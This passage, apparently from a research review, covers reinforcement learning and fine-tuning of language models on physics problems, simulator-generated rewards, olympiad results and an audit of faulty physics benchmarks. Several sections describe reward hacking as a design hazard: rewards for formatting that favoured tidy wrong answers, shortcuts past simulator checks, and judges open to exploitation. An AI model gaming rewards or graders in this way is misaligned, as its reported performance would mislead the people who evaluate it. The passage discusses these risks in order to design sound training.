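SFT requires solutions for the model to imitate. Companies do not publish the full reasoning of the leading proprietary models, so the team used three large open models as teachers. Each teacher attempted every training problem five times, and the team kept only the correct solutions. The SFT model in the table below was trained on 3,761 solutions to Easy problems from one teacher, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B. Generating solutions with all three teachers took 144 GPU-hours, and training the SFT model took five.

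| Test set (mean@5, %) | Before training | After RLVR | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 39.4 ± 1.8 | 54.1 ± 1.4 | 58.4 ± 1.7 |
| Medium | 26.7 ± 1.5 | 43.2 ± 1.4 | 45.4 ± 1.6 |
| Hard | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 1.2 ± 0.5 | 0.5 ± 0.3 |
| Textbooks and courses | 8.8 ± 0.4 | 14.4 ± 0.5 | 10.1 ± 0.5 |
| Physics papers | 19.1 ± 0.6 | 25.0 ± 0.6 | 19.5 ± 0.6 |
| TPBench | 25.7 ± 1.6 | 31.4 ± 1.4 | 29.0 ± 1.5 |

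RLVR on Easy problems raised the model's score more on Medium problems than on Easy ones, so the model did not simply memorise a type of question. On the two human-written sets and TPBench, the model gained between 5.6 and 5.9 percentage points. It still solved almost none of the Hard problems.

SFT did better than RLVR on the Easy and Medium problems, which came from the same source as its training data. SFT gained almost nothing on the exercises from physics papers, while RLVR gained 5.9 points.

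To estimate the ± values, the team generated 100 attempts per problem, repeatedly drew five at random, and recorded how much the score varied. The values therefore reflect randomness in the model's answers to these problems but not in the choice of problems, which could be considerable with only 80 in each synthetic set. The evidence that RLVR transfers better than SFT comes mainly from the more than 800 human-written exercises. On TPBench, which has 57 problems, RLVR leads by only 2.4 points.

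RLVR's gains on TPBench came mostly from greater reliability, as pass@5 barely changed, from 40.3% to 41.1%. The largest gain was at level 2, from 67% to 80%. At level 5, the model never gave a correct answer before or after training. On the textbook exercises, however, pass@5 rose from 21.1% to 29.5%, so the model began to solve problems it had rarely or never solved before.

Contamination could in principle explain some of the improvement. The textbooks may have been in DeepSeek-7B's original training data, and the problems Gemini generated may include material it had memorized from them. Woodward and colleagues point out that the gain was just as large on TPBench, which is mostly private. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because the textbook score started much lower, so a similar gain in points was a much larger gain in proportion.

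### Does RLVR really transfer better?

The result fits the claim in the title of a well-known paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025). In its experiments with rule-based and visual tasks, models trained with reinforcement learning handled new variants that models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) struggled with. Later work has disputed this claim, mostly by arguing that the comparison was unfair to SFT.

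Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and tested it on other kinds of reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) transferred worse than reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when SFT used one correct solution per problem and RLVR used eight attempts. Giving SFT as many correct solutions as RLVR had found, about 39,000, nearly closed the gap. Adding 98,000 wrong solutions, to match the total number of attempts, closed it altogether, which suggests that even failed attempts contain useful steps.

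The imbalance in the physics experiment was much larger, with about 280,000 attempts for RLVR against 3,761 solutions for SFT. A bigger set of solutions might well have narrowed the gap. SFT models trained on Medium problems, or on all three levels together, did better on the human-written exercises than the SFT model in the table, which also suggests that its training data limited its performance.

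However, Hou and colleagues' best SFT data came mostly from a model they had already trained with RLVR, so someone who wants to avoid reinforcement learning can't follow their recipe.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, found that performance on unfamiliar tasks often dips early in SFT and recovers only with longer training. This probably doesn't explain the physics result, because Woodward and colleagues tried ten passes through the data instead of five and saw no improvement. Ren and colleagues' finding about model size seems more relevant. With identical data, a 14-billion-parameter model learned reasoning habits that transferred to other fields, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model mostly learned to write at length. In a separate comparison using the same problems and number of updates, their 14-billion-parameter model did better on all five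 reasoning benchmarks after SFT than after GRPO. Ren and colleagues did not match the total computing, and they do not conclude that SFT is better in general.

The choice of teacher made a surprising difference in the physics experiment. The teacher that solved the fewest training problems produced the best student:

| Teacher | Share of Easy training problems solved | Average length of a solution (tokens) | Student's score on Easy validation |
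|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 87.7% | about 5,200 | 58.4% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 91.4% | about 2,000 | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 96.0% | about 11,700 | 47.3% |

Woodward and colleagues think that Qwen3-30B-A3B's solutions were closest in length and style to what DeepSeek-7B already wrote, so training could refine how the student wrote solutions instead of replacing it. Hou and colleagues similarly found that solutions from a version of the student itself transferred better than solutions from a stronger model. RLVR is the extreme case, since the model learns only from its own attempts.

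On this evidence, RLVR transferred better than SFT in the physics experiment, but it used more than four times as much compute and had far more attempts to learn from. A comparison with equal data would be needed to show that the advantage comes from the method.

### Which mistakes went away

The team also wanted to know how the model's reasoning had changed. The reasoning of a model like DeepSeek-7B is hard to read because it runs to thousands of tokens, full of false starts. When the team gave a strong language model an entire attempt and asked for the errors, it often pointed to an argument that the small model had already abandoned.

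They therefore used three stages. The open model gpt-oss-120B split the reference solution into steps. It then cut the false starts and repetitions from the student's attempt, without rewording anything, and divided the rest into 5 to 15 steps. Finally, it compared the two and sorted each error into one of four categories:

- Factual errors include wrong physics, a misread question and a contradiction of an earlier result. One attempt claimed that the square of the matrix γ⁵ is −1, when it is 1.
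- Mathematical errors are mistakes in algebra or calculus, such as expanding (2x − 1)² as x² − 2x + 1.
- Logical errors are conclusions that don't follow. In one case the model showed that a quantity grows as z² and concluded that it scales as z⁻².
- Executional errors arise when the model turns its answer into code. One derivation ended correctly with 1/4, but the code returned 1/3.

For each method, the analysis covered the 20 Easy validation problems that improved most. RLVR cut wrong attempts from 1,378 to 480 out of 2,000, and SFT cut them from 1,499 to 493. On the ten problems in both groups, major factual errors fell from 0.55 per wrong attempt to 0.28 after RLVR and 0.32 after SFT. Mathematical errors rose from 0.50 per wrong attempt to 0.64 after RLVR and 0.60 after SFT.

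Woodward and colleagues conclude that training mainly improved the model's grasp of the facts and that algebra is now the main obstacle. This would be surprising, because RLVR never shows the model a correct fact. A likely explanation is that the model already recalled the right fact on some attempts, and the rewards made it do so more often.

The conclusion is less certain than the count of wrong attempts. After training, the remaining failures come from a different and probably harder mix of problems, so the pattern of errors could change even if the model handled each problem's algebra as before. The error categories are also somewhat subjective. As a check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the errors in 52 attempts from the same condensed steps. It found 16 factual errors, while gpt-oss-120B found 26, although their counts of mathematical errors were close (83 and 80).

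The analysis also counted how often the model corrected itself with phrases such as "Let me recalculate". RLVR barely changed the overall average of about 24 corrections per attempt, but the average rose from 12.9 to 20.6 in correct attempts and fell from 31.4 to 27.7 in wrong ones. The team interprets this as RLVR shifting effort towards problems the model could solve. But a trained model also solves harder problems, which take more work, and that alone would raise the average for correct attempts.

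SFT had a clearer effect. The average number of self-corrections dropped to 14.4, while wrong attempts grew from about 9,400 tokens to 12,500. The student model seems to have copied its teacher's verbosity, much as Ren and colleagues' smallest model did.

### Faults in the synthetic problems

Physicists use different conventions, such as whether time or space gets the minus sign in spacetime distances, and the choice can reverse the sign of an answer. To make each problem precise, Woodward and colleagues had Gemini list its conventions. The most serious fault was that some of these lists revealed so much of the method that little was left to solve.

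The team noticed this only after the RLVR run. When they corrected the validation problems, the trained model's score fell from about 60% to 54%. All the scores in the results table use the corrected problems, so the comparison with the untrained model is fair. The training problems probably had the same fault, which would mean some rewards went to answers that required little physics.

This kind of hint is easy to miss. One adapted exercise printed in the paper lists, among its conventions, the approximate value of a mathematical function in the limit the solver needs, which is a step in the calculation rather than a convention. For future data, the team recommends one fixed list of conventions for all problems.

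They found other faults by hand:

- Fewer than 5% of the early problems by Gemini 2.5 Pro were ambiguous or had a wrong reference solution. The quality ratings and GPT-5's check came in response to this.
- Randomly chosen test inputs often made no physical sense, so the grader was testing how robust the code was. The team told Gemini to stay within physical limits.
- One reference function worked for only some of its test inputs and so rejected solutions that were better than itself.

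The labels were misleading in a different way. In the Easy set, DeepSeek-7B found the postgraduate problems easier than the undergraduate ones, with 48.7% correct before training against 33.0%. A postgraduate problem on gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, shows why. It gives a formula for the probability amplitude that four gluons scatter, proportional to

⟨12⟩⁴ / (⟨12⟩⟨23⟩⟨34⟩⟨41⟩),

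and asks what happens if every bracket that contains a 1 is multiplied by z. The numerator gains a factor z⁴ and the denominator z², so the whole expression grows by z². The formula comes from an advanced course, but the solver only has to count.

Woodward and colleagues suspect that Gemini compensated for advanced topics by writing simpler questions about them. In their data, difficulty depended much more on the length of the derivation than on the level of the topic. Reference solutions averaged about 2,700 characters for Easy problems, 3,300 for Medium and 4,600 for Hard, but within the Easy set they were slightly shorter for more advanced topics. A model that does well on "postgraduate" problems of this kind knows the vocabulary but may still fail at a long undergraduate calculation.

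### One small model, and the limits of its teachers

The experiment shows that training on about a thousand synthetic problems can make a small model better at solving physics problems, including ones written by people. The team also tried RLVR on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a smaller but newer model, but could not improve it. They suspect that its makers had already optimised it so heavily that it had little room to improve.

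Without any of this training, that model solved 69.5% of the Easy problems, 35.4% of the exercises from physics papers and 38.9% of TPBench. It beat both trained versions of DeepSeek-7B on all six test sets. Some of what DeepSeek-7B learned may therefore be general skill that a better model already has, in which case the same data would improve a frontier model less.

A smaller experiment suggests that the range of training problems matters, since gains transferred broadly only in the runs that covered a broad set of topics. The team trained DeepSeek-7B on 35 problems about fermions, the class of particles that includes electrons. Its score on other fermion problems in the Easy set rose from 14.5% to 25.5%, but its score on the rest of quantum field theory did not improve.

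Woodward and colleagues argue that when a stronger model writes and solves the training problems, that teacher's knowledge of physics limits what the student can learn, even in RLVR, where the student never sees the teacher's reasoning. This limit was not a practical concern for DeepSeek-7B, which solved 54% of the Easy problems after RLVR, compared with 89% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from the same family as the teacher.

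The limit is also not necessarily strict. The teacher's answers determine which problems can carry a reward, but the student can find its own methods, and training on Easy problems did improve its results on Medium ones. A student might in principle surpass its teacher in the same way, but this experiment does not test that.

The limit is more serious for a company training the strongest model, because no better model can write or check the problems. A filter like GPT-5's check would remove the problems just beyond current ability, which are the ones the company would most want to use. Rewards then have to come from other sources, such as experts, exact calculations or simulations. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an early example, in which an open model improved on particle-physics tasks using automatic rewards,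 without human-written solutions.

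## Olympiad problems and physics simulators as sources of reward

Physics offers few ready-made problems for training. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 1% of the 800,000 question-and-answer pairs used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 dealt with the sciences. Researchers have therefore turned to two sources of answers that don't depend on a better model. One is competitions such as the International Physics Olympiad (IPhO), an annual contest for school students. Its theory exam has three long problems at the level of first-year university physics, worth 30 points in total, and the organizers provide official solutions. The other is physics simulators, programs that calculate how objects move.

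### From a simulated scene to a reward

Prabhudesai and colleagues first tried giving language models a simulator as a tool, but the models often failed to write simulation code that ran and was physically accurate. The team then used the simulator to produce questions instead. Their method, Sim2Reason, has five steps:

1. A program builds a random scene from parts such as blocks, pulleys, springs and slopes. Fixed rules determine which parts can connect, and the program varies only quantities that affect the physics, such as the mass of a hanging block.
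2. The simulator MuJoCo runs the scene and records positions, velocities, forces and energies. If the acceleration suddenly jumps, for example because a block has hit a pulley, the program discards the rest of the recording.
3. The program picks an object, a quantity and a time, and fills in a template such as "What is the velocity of block A at time 3 s?" The recorded value becomes the reference solution.
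4. A filter removes questions that a solver could answer correctly while ignoring part of the scene.
5. During training, an answer earns a reward if it is within 5% of the recorded value.

Suppose blocks of 3 kg and 2 kg hang from a string over a very light pulley. The heavier block falls with acceleration g(3 − 2)/(3 + 2) ≈ 1.96 m/s², so after two seconds its speed is 3.92 m/s. Any answer between about 3.73 and 4.12 m/s receives the reward. A solver who forgets that the lighter block also accelerates divides by 3 instead of 5, gets 6.5 m/s and receives no reward.

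The 5% margin allows for the simulator's approximations, but it can also let mistakes through. If the pulley were a solid disc of 0.2 kg, a solver who ignored its mass would overestimate the speed by about 2% and still earn the reward.

The filter in step 4 removes questions that can be answered with larger shortcuts. For example, when a block sits on a movable wedge, a weak model may treat the two as a single object, which sometimes gives the right number. The program therefore removes parts of the scene one at a time, or joins moving parts together, and reruns the simulation. If the answer stays the same, it drops the question, which removed about 15% of the questions.

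The training algorithm compares attempts within a group, much like GRPO in the quantum field theory experiment. Most of the models trained for 200 steps with 32 questions per step, or about 6,400 questions, none written by people.

### Gains on real olympiad problems

The main test was a set of 77 mechanics questions from IPhO exams between 1967 and 2025, with written descriptions in place of the diagrams. Prabhudesai and colleagues also used 512 mechanics problems from an Indian textbook. All the models belong to Alibaba's open Qwen family:

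| Model | IPhO before | IPhO after | Textbook before | Textbook after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.7% | 15.1% | 44.5% | 46.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.1% | 20.5% | 49.3% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% | 50.6% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% | 53.9% | 59.0% |

One IPhO question is worth 1.3 percentage points, so most of these gains amount to three or four questions. A single model could gain that much by luck, but luck is less likely to explain why five models all improved on both tests.

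In one example, a satellite circles the Earth at speed v when its engine misfires and gives it a sudden push of speed βv straight towards the Earth. The task is to find how large β must be for the satellite to escape, which requires a speed of √2·v. The push is at right angles to the motion, so the new speed is v√(1 + β²), which reaches √2·v at β = 1. The trained model got this right, while the untrained model added and subtracted the speeds as if they lay along the same line and answered √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41.

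The team used the 3B model to test which parts of the method mattered:

| Training data | IPhO score |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 5.7% |
| Reverse questions (find a mass from a velocity) | 5.8% |
| Numerical questions without the shortcut filter | 7.1% |
| Symbolic questions (answer is a formula) | 7.5% |
| 17,000 human-written mathematics problems | 10.0% |
| Mathematics problems and simulator questions | 10.4% |
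| Numerical questions with the filter | 13.2% |

The filter made a large difference even though it removes only 15% of the questions. Training on the mathematics problems, which contain no physics, produced more than half as large a gain as training on the simulator. Much of what the model learned from the simulator may therefore be general skill at calculation. The simulator also improved the 32B model's scores on two mathematics tests, by 1.7 and 4.4 points.

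SFT on 200,000 examples with solutions by OpenAI models lowered the 32B model's IPhO score from 19.8% to 15.9%. A shortage of solutions doesn't explain this drop, though it may explain why SFT lagged in the quantum field theory experiment. Solutions closer to the model's own style might have worked better.

### Training on the olympiads themselves: P1 and P1-VL

The P1 models learned from human-written problems instead. The original P1 reads only text and trained on more than 5,000 problems from olympiads and textbooks. Its successor, described in *P1-VL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), can also read diagrams. It trained on 8,033 problems, of which 4,126 come from olympiads up to 2023 and the rest from undergraduate textbooks and competition guides. The team started with 13,432 problems and removed proofs, drawing tasks and questions with missing figures. Three models then extracted the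 final answers from the written solutions, and the team kept a problem only if at least two models agreed.

An olympiad problem often has several parts. P1-VL earns 1 or 0 for each answer, and the reward is the average, so three correct answers out of four earn 0.75. A rule-based program checks every answer during training. Luo and colleagues left out an LLM judge to prevent the model from learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

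The team also filtered the problems by difficulty. A 30-billion-parameter model attempted each problem 72 times, and they dropped those it solved more than 70% of the time. If the model never solved a problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash checked whether the question was complete and repaired it where possible. In later stages of training, the team lowered the 70% limit to 50%.

The test was HiPhO, a collection of 13 olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025 with the scores that human contestants needed for medals:

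| Model | Average score (maximum 52.9) | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B, before training | 29.7 | 8 | 5 |
| P1-VL-30B | 35.0 | 9 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, before training | 33.9 | 10 | 3 |
| P1-VL-235B | 39.3 | 12 | 1 |
| P1-235B (text only) | 35.9 | 12 | 1 |

Medal counts understate the effect of training on the smaller model and overstate it on the larger one. Both models' average scores rose by a little over five points, but the 30B model gained one gold medal and the 235B model gained two. The larger model had already reached gold level on ten exams before this training.

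Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the exams and gave full marks for any correct final answer, regardless of the reasoning. Huang (2026), in *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent*, argues that this inflates scores when a model reaches the right answer by incorrect reasoning. Human contestants could lose marks for such reasoning.

Prabhudesai and colleagues compared their simulator-trained Qwen3-30B with the 30B version of P1 on their 77 questions. The simulator-trained model scored 40.0% and P1 scored 38.6%, a difference of about one question. The result is still encouraging for simulators, which produce new problems without human authors. But the comparison covers only mechanics, the only subject of the simulator's problems, while P1 was trained on all of olympiad physics.

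### Should a wrong answer earn partial credit?

Most wrong solutions contain some correct physics, so giving them all a reward of zero seems wasteful. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) tested partial credit on an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. One version of the model received 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other could also earn 0.10 for marking a final answer, 0.15 for using recognisable units and 0.20 for writing a well-formed fraction, and could lose 0.25 for violating a conservation law, with the total capped at 1.

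On PhyX, a multiple-choice test with 1,000 questions in the version Yang used, the model scored 78.0% after training with the plain reward and 78.3% after training with the reward that included physics components, a difference of three questions. Random variation in the choice of questions alone gives a score near 78% a standard error of √(0.78 × 0.22/1000), or about 1.3 points, so the comparison can't show which reward is better. It also can't show that the two are equally good, because PhyX distinguishes poorly between models. Before training, the 8B model scored 73.7% on it and a model four times as large scored 73.8%.

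Tests without multiple choice separated the two rewards more clearly:

| Test | Plain reward | With physics components | Spread over three plain-reward runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhyX (multiple choice) | 78.0% | 78.3% | ±0.3 |
| PhysReason | 32.2% | 23.3% | ±6.4 |
| PhysUniBench | 37.0% | 37.7% | ±3.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 45.4% | 40.5% | ±1.5 |
| PhysOlym-A | 25.6% | 19.2% | ±1.7 |

The plain reward's lead is largest on PhysReason, but repeated runs vary so much there that this lead is not the most convincing. Its leads on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A are three to four times the usual spread between runs. Yang ran the more complicated reward only once, so even these results need repeating.

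They have a good explanation, though. A correct answer already earns the maximum of 1, so the bonuses affect only wrong answers. In Yang's example, the correct force is 19.6 newtons. An attempt that ends in 42.0 earns 0.45 if it has proper units and a neat fraction, while one that ends in 19.8 earns 0.25 if it has the units but no fraction. Training then favours the better-presented attempt over the one that is nearly right.

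A graded reward can instead measure how close the answer is. Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, trained models to write programs that solve partial differential equations, which describe things like the spread of heat or the flow of water. Two such programs can both run and still differ enormously in accuracy. The reward is

R = V · exp(−E/T) · exp(−D/T′).

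V is 1 if the program runs and returns finite numbers in the right format, and 0 otherwise. E is the relative error compared with a trusted numerical solution. D measures whether the result satisfies the original equation about as well as the trusted solution does. T and T′ set how strict the grading is. For example, with T = 0.1 and D = 0, an error of 1% scores 0.90, 10% scores 0.37, and 50% scores less than 0.01.

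Suppose a grader accepts any error below a tolerance drawn at random from an exponential distribution with mean T. It accepts an error E with probability exp(−E/T), so the graded reward is the average result of many right-or-wrong checks with different tolerances. The graded reward also gives the training algorithm something to learn from when every program in a group runs, because the more accurate programs earn higher rewards.

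Cai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with two rewards, V alone and V · exp(−E/T). V alone rewards any program that runs, even if its answer is badly wrong. Adding the accuracy term raised the share of single attempts that passed from 58% to 71% on the kinds of equation used in training, and from 3% to 10% on new kinds. This shows that the reward should depend on accuracy, but not that it has to change gradually with the error. A fairer comparison would use a right-or-wrong reward with a fixed limit on the error, like the 5% margin in Sim2Reason.

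### A perfect score at the olympiad

The strongest general models now do much better at olympiads than the specially trained open ones. Huang built an agent from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and ran it five times on the IPhO 2025 theory problems. It scored 30 out of 30 every time under human grading.

The agent writes two or four solutions to each part of a problem and has the model compare and merge them. If a figure requires measurements, the agent can write Python code to measure distances in pixels. The comparison step was necessary because, in two parts of one problem, five of the 20 first attempts had a wrong minus sign. In one case, this turned a force that drives a mass away from the centre into one that pulls it back. Huang suspects that the model had seen too many springs in training. When the model compared a solution with the wrong sign to one with the right sign, it always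 chose correctly.

Huang warns that contamination could have helped the model. The exam took place in July 2025, and Google released the model in February 2026. Its official knowledge cutoff is January 2025, but Huang points out that such dates probably describe only the first stage of training, and developers may add newer problems later. This concern doesn't apply to an earlier agent, whose model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came out before the exam. Qiu, Shi and colleagues (2025) report in *Physics Supernova* that this agent averaged 23.5 points, also under human grading, a score that would have placed it 14th among 406 contestants.

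Results on newer exams suggest that models can do well on problems they haven't seen. *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, released in December 2025, on the IPhO theory exam of July 2026. The model scored 28.0 out of 30, up from 25.2 on the 2025 exam, and 150 out of 150 on the 2026 US olympiad. An LLM judge graded these exams. On the 2025 IPhO, two such judges gave totals within one point of those given by former medalists. In *Mastering Olympiad-Level Physics with Artificial Intelligence* (Jian, Li and colleagues, 2025), a different system scored 313 out of 320 on the Chinese Physics Olympiad, well above the best human contestant.

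*PhysElite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 11,586 problems from the practice material of 15 prize-winning school students. The best model answered 33.7% correctly, compared with 48.5% for the students. Gemini 3 Pro, which reached gold level on all 13 HiPhO exams, scored only 21.8%. Part of that drop comes from stricter scoring, since a problem counts only if the final answer is right. The students may also have done better because they had seen some of the problems before. But the older o3-mini scored 26.2%, more than Gemini 3 Pro, without seeing any diagrams, which is hard to explain if the test mainly measures skill at physics. The settings, answer matching or reference solutions may be at fault.

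### From school mechanics to theoretical physics

Training on simulated mechanics improves results on other mechanics problems, especially those that resemble the simulator's. The 32B model's largest gain, from 34.4% to 52.3%, was on questions from an Indian university entrance exam that cover much the same situations as the simulator. Training also raised its score from zero to four correct answers in eight attempts on a problem the simulator could not produce, about a rocket leaving a planet near a star.

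The best evidence for transfer to advanced physics comes from PHYSICS, a benchmark with four levels. The same model's score rose from 32.2% to 37.8% on postgraduate problems, the largest gain at any level, but barely changed on undergraduate problems, from 47.9% to 48.4%. If the model had become better at advanced physics in general, its undergraduate score should have risen too. All of these problems were about mechanics, so even the postgraduate gain is little evidence of better reasoning about quantum fields or the early universe.

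Olympiad training has broader effects, but some don't look specific to physics. On a separate test of olympiad-style science questions, P1-VL-235B gained 7.7 points in physics and 9.4 in chemistry, although it had trained only on physics. Yang's model improved from 8.0% to 26.3% on new olympiad problems but still failed at graduate-level perturbation theory. Yang attributes this failure to the model's lack of physics knowledge, which a reward for correct answers does not supply.

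The form of the answer is another obstacle, because theorists usually want a formula and Sim2Reason worked best with numerical questions. After training, Qwen3-30B's accuracy on the simulator's symbolic questions fell slightly, from 8.8% to 8.0%. Neither Prabhudesai and colleagues nor Yang tested their models on TPBench or CritPt, so the closest evidence for theoretical physics remains the small model that Woodward and colleagues trained directly on quantum field theory.

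## The Yale audit: why six physics benchmarks scored models too low

A score of 32% on CritPt means that a model failed two-thirds of the challenges only if the questions, reference solutions and grader are all sound. In September 2026, Ali Ansari, John Sous and colleagues, most of them at Yale University, published an audit that checked these parts of six physics benchmarks. The low scores had puzzled the team because physicists who used the same models in their own work reported much better results. The team concluded that most of the apparent mistakes were due to errors in the tests.

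### Six benchmarks and three kinds of error

| Benchmark | Contents | Questions in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate exercises | 100, drawn at random from 5,520 |
| PHYBench | Problems from school to olympiad level, proposed by physics students | The 100 with published solutions, out of 500 |
| PRISM-Physics | Advanced problems, with marks for individual steps that the audit did not use | 100, drawn at random from 833 without images |
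| HLE-Physics | Graduate-level physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test by experts in many subjects | 202 without images |
| CMT-Benchmark | Researchers' questions on condensed matter theory | 50 |
| CritPt | Small research projects | 56 of 70 |

UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics draw on public exercises and exams, so models may have seen some of the problems in training. Experts wrote the questions in the other three. The team left out 14 CritPt challenges because it did not have enough experts in the right subfields.

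The team examined only apparent failures on UGPhysics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and HLE-Physics. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 502 questions, and each benchmark's grader marked the answers. The model had up to five attempts per question on HLE-Physics and PHYBench, and one on the other two. The graders rejected every attempt at 250 questions, and physics PhD students reviewed one rejected answer for each. Each student chose an area of expertise and could skip questions outside it.

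The team had no scores for individual questions on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, so it had every question reviewed by one specialist in its subfield. Each CritPt reviewer was either a faculty member or a researcher endorsed by one.

Every case received one of three labels:

- **Model error:** the question and the reference solution are sound, but the model's answer is wrong.
- **Grader error:** the question and the reference solution are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejected it.
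- **Benchmark error:** the question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, or the reference solution is wrong.

The benchmark-error label took precedence over the other two. It therefore means that the material was faulty, but the model may still have been wrong.

| Benchmark | All errors | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
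| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 32 | 2 | unknown | 30 |
| CritPt | 26 | 5 | unknown | 21 |
| All six | 308 | 19 (6%) | 95 (31%) | 194 (63%) |

The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) gave a different figure, 12 model errors in 250 wrong answers, and presented it as the result for all six tests. That figure covers only HLE-Physics (8 model errors), PHYBench (3), PRISM-Physics (0) and UGPhysics (1). The other seven model errors were on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark.

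The figure of 250 is easier to interpret than the total of 308 because it counts only answers that a grader rejected. The total also includes every flawed question the team counted on CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, whether or not the original grader had marked the model wrong.

The labels also required judgment. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 answers and disagreed on 56 of them (29%), which a third reviewer settled. In 34 of the disputes, the reviewers disagreed only about whether the benchmark or its grader was at fault. In the other 22, one reviewer blamed the model. Even if the model was wrong in all 22, as well as in the 12 cases that ended up as model errors, it would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or 14%.

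### Equal formulas with different marks

PHYBench and PRISM-Physics accounted for 88 of the 95 grader errors. Both use fixed rules to compare a model's answer with the reference solution, and these rules often failed to match equivalent formulas written in different forms.

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls of weight P touch each other on a smooth surface, with a rope around them at the height of their centres. A fourth identical ball rests on top. The task is to find the tension T in the rope.

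1. The four centres form a regular tetrahedron. A force between the top ball and a lower one therefore has a vertical part of √(2/3) and a horizontal part of 1/√3.
2. Three such forces, each of size N, hold up the top ball, so 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6.
3. Each lower ball is pushed outwards with a force of N/√3 = P/(3√2).
4. The rope pulls each lower ball inwards along two sides of a triangle, with a combined force of √3·T. Setting this equal to P/(3√2) gives T = P/(3√6).

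GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6). Multiplying the top and bottom by √6 gives √6P/18, which is the reference solution, but PHYBench's grader gave the model zero.

The grader uses Expression Edit Distance (EED), which scores an answer by how much editing it would take to turn it into the reference formula. This allows partial credit for a formula with, for example, one wrong coefficient. But a correct answer can lose points for being written differently from the reference, and a sign error may lose few points because it changes only one symbol. TPBench's method of putting numbers into both formulas would have shown that the two tensions agree.

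PRISM-Physics made similar mistakes. In a problem about a diver slowing down in water, the model also scored zero for an answer that differed from the reference only in details such as writing (bV₀/m)t instead of bV₀t/m.

HLE-Physics uses an LLM judge, and UGPhysics combines one with fixed rules. The audit found only seven grader errors across the two. In early 2025, GPT-4o often could not tell whether two complicated expressions in TPBench were equal, so judges seem to have improved a great deal. However, the audit could detect only right answers that a judge had rejected, not wrong answers that it had accepted.

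### Questions and answers with mistakes in them

A hard CritPt challenge about the Kitaev honeycomb model is impossible to grade because of a small omission. The model describes quantum spins on a honeycomb lattice. Each spin interacts with its three neighbours, through its x component with one, its y component with another and its z component with the third. The solver must find how many lowest-energy states a small lattice has when every interaction has strength J = 1, how many of those states are in the "flux-free" group, and their energy to three decimal places.

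The question does not specify what J multiplies. Some physicists write the interaction with Pauli matrices σ, whose values are ±1, and others use spin operators S = σ/2, whose values are ±1/2. The product of two spin operators is a quarter of the product of two Pauli matrices. The lowest energy of a single pair of neighbours is therefore −1 with Pauli matrices and −1/4 with spin operators, and the energy of the whole lattice also differs by a factor of four.

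Both conventions give the same two counts of states. But CritPt accepts an answer only if every part is right, so a solver who does the physics correctly but uses the other convention scores zero. The reviewer repaired the question by writing out the energy formula with Pauli matrices. Reviewers found flaws in 21 of the 56 CritPt challenges, repaired 19 and dropped the other two.

Other questions were clear but had wrong reference solutions. In one from HLE-Physics, an observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees an angle of 90 degrees between stars 1 and 2, and 135 degrees between star 3 and each of them. The problem is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer, where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4.

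Motion changes the angles, but according to special relativity it leaves this combination unchanged:

(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃) / [(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄)].

It equals 1 for the first observer, because all the angles are the same, so it equals 1 for the second observer too. The answer is therefore

(1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59.

The model answered correctly. The reference solution was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. According to the reviewer, its author did the algebra correctly but made an arithmetic error in the last line.

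A PRISM-Physics question asked how long an electron took to reach a detector. It listed three possible times but gave no distance or speed. The model replied that there was not enough information. The reference solution was 33 nanoseconds.

### Scores before and after correction

Sous and colleagues then tested the models on the corrected benchmarks, with four attempts per question and an LLM judge adapted from Humanity's Last Exam. They had repaired flawed questions where they could in CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, and dropped the flawed questions from the other four benchmarks.

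The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol. All scores are mean@4 except the original CritPt score, which is a mean@5 from Artificial Analysis. The last column is each score multiplied by the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Score | Correct answers per attempt at the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
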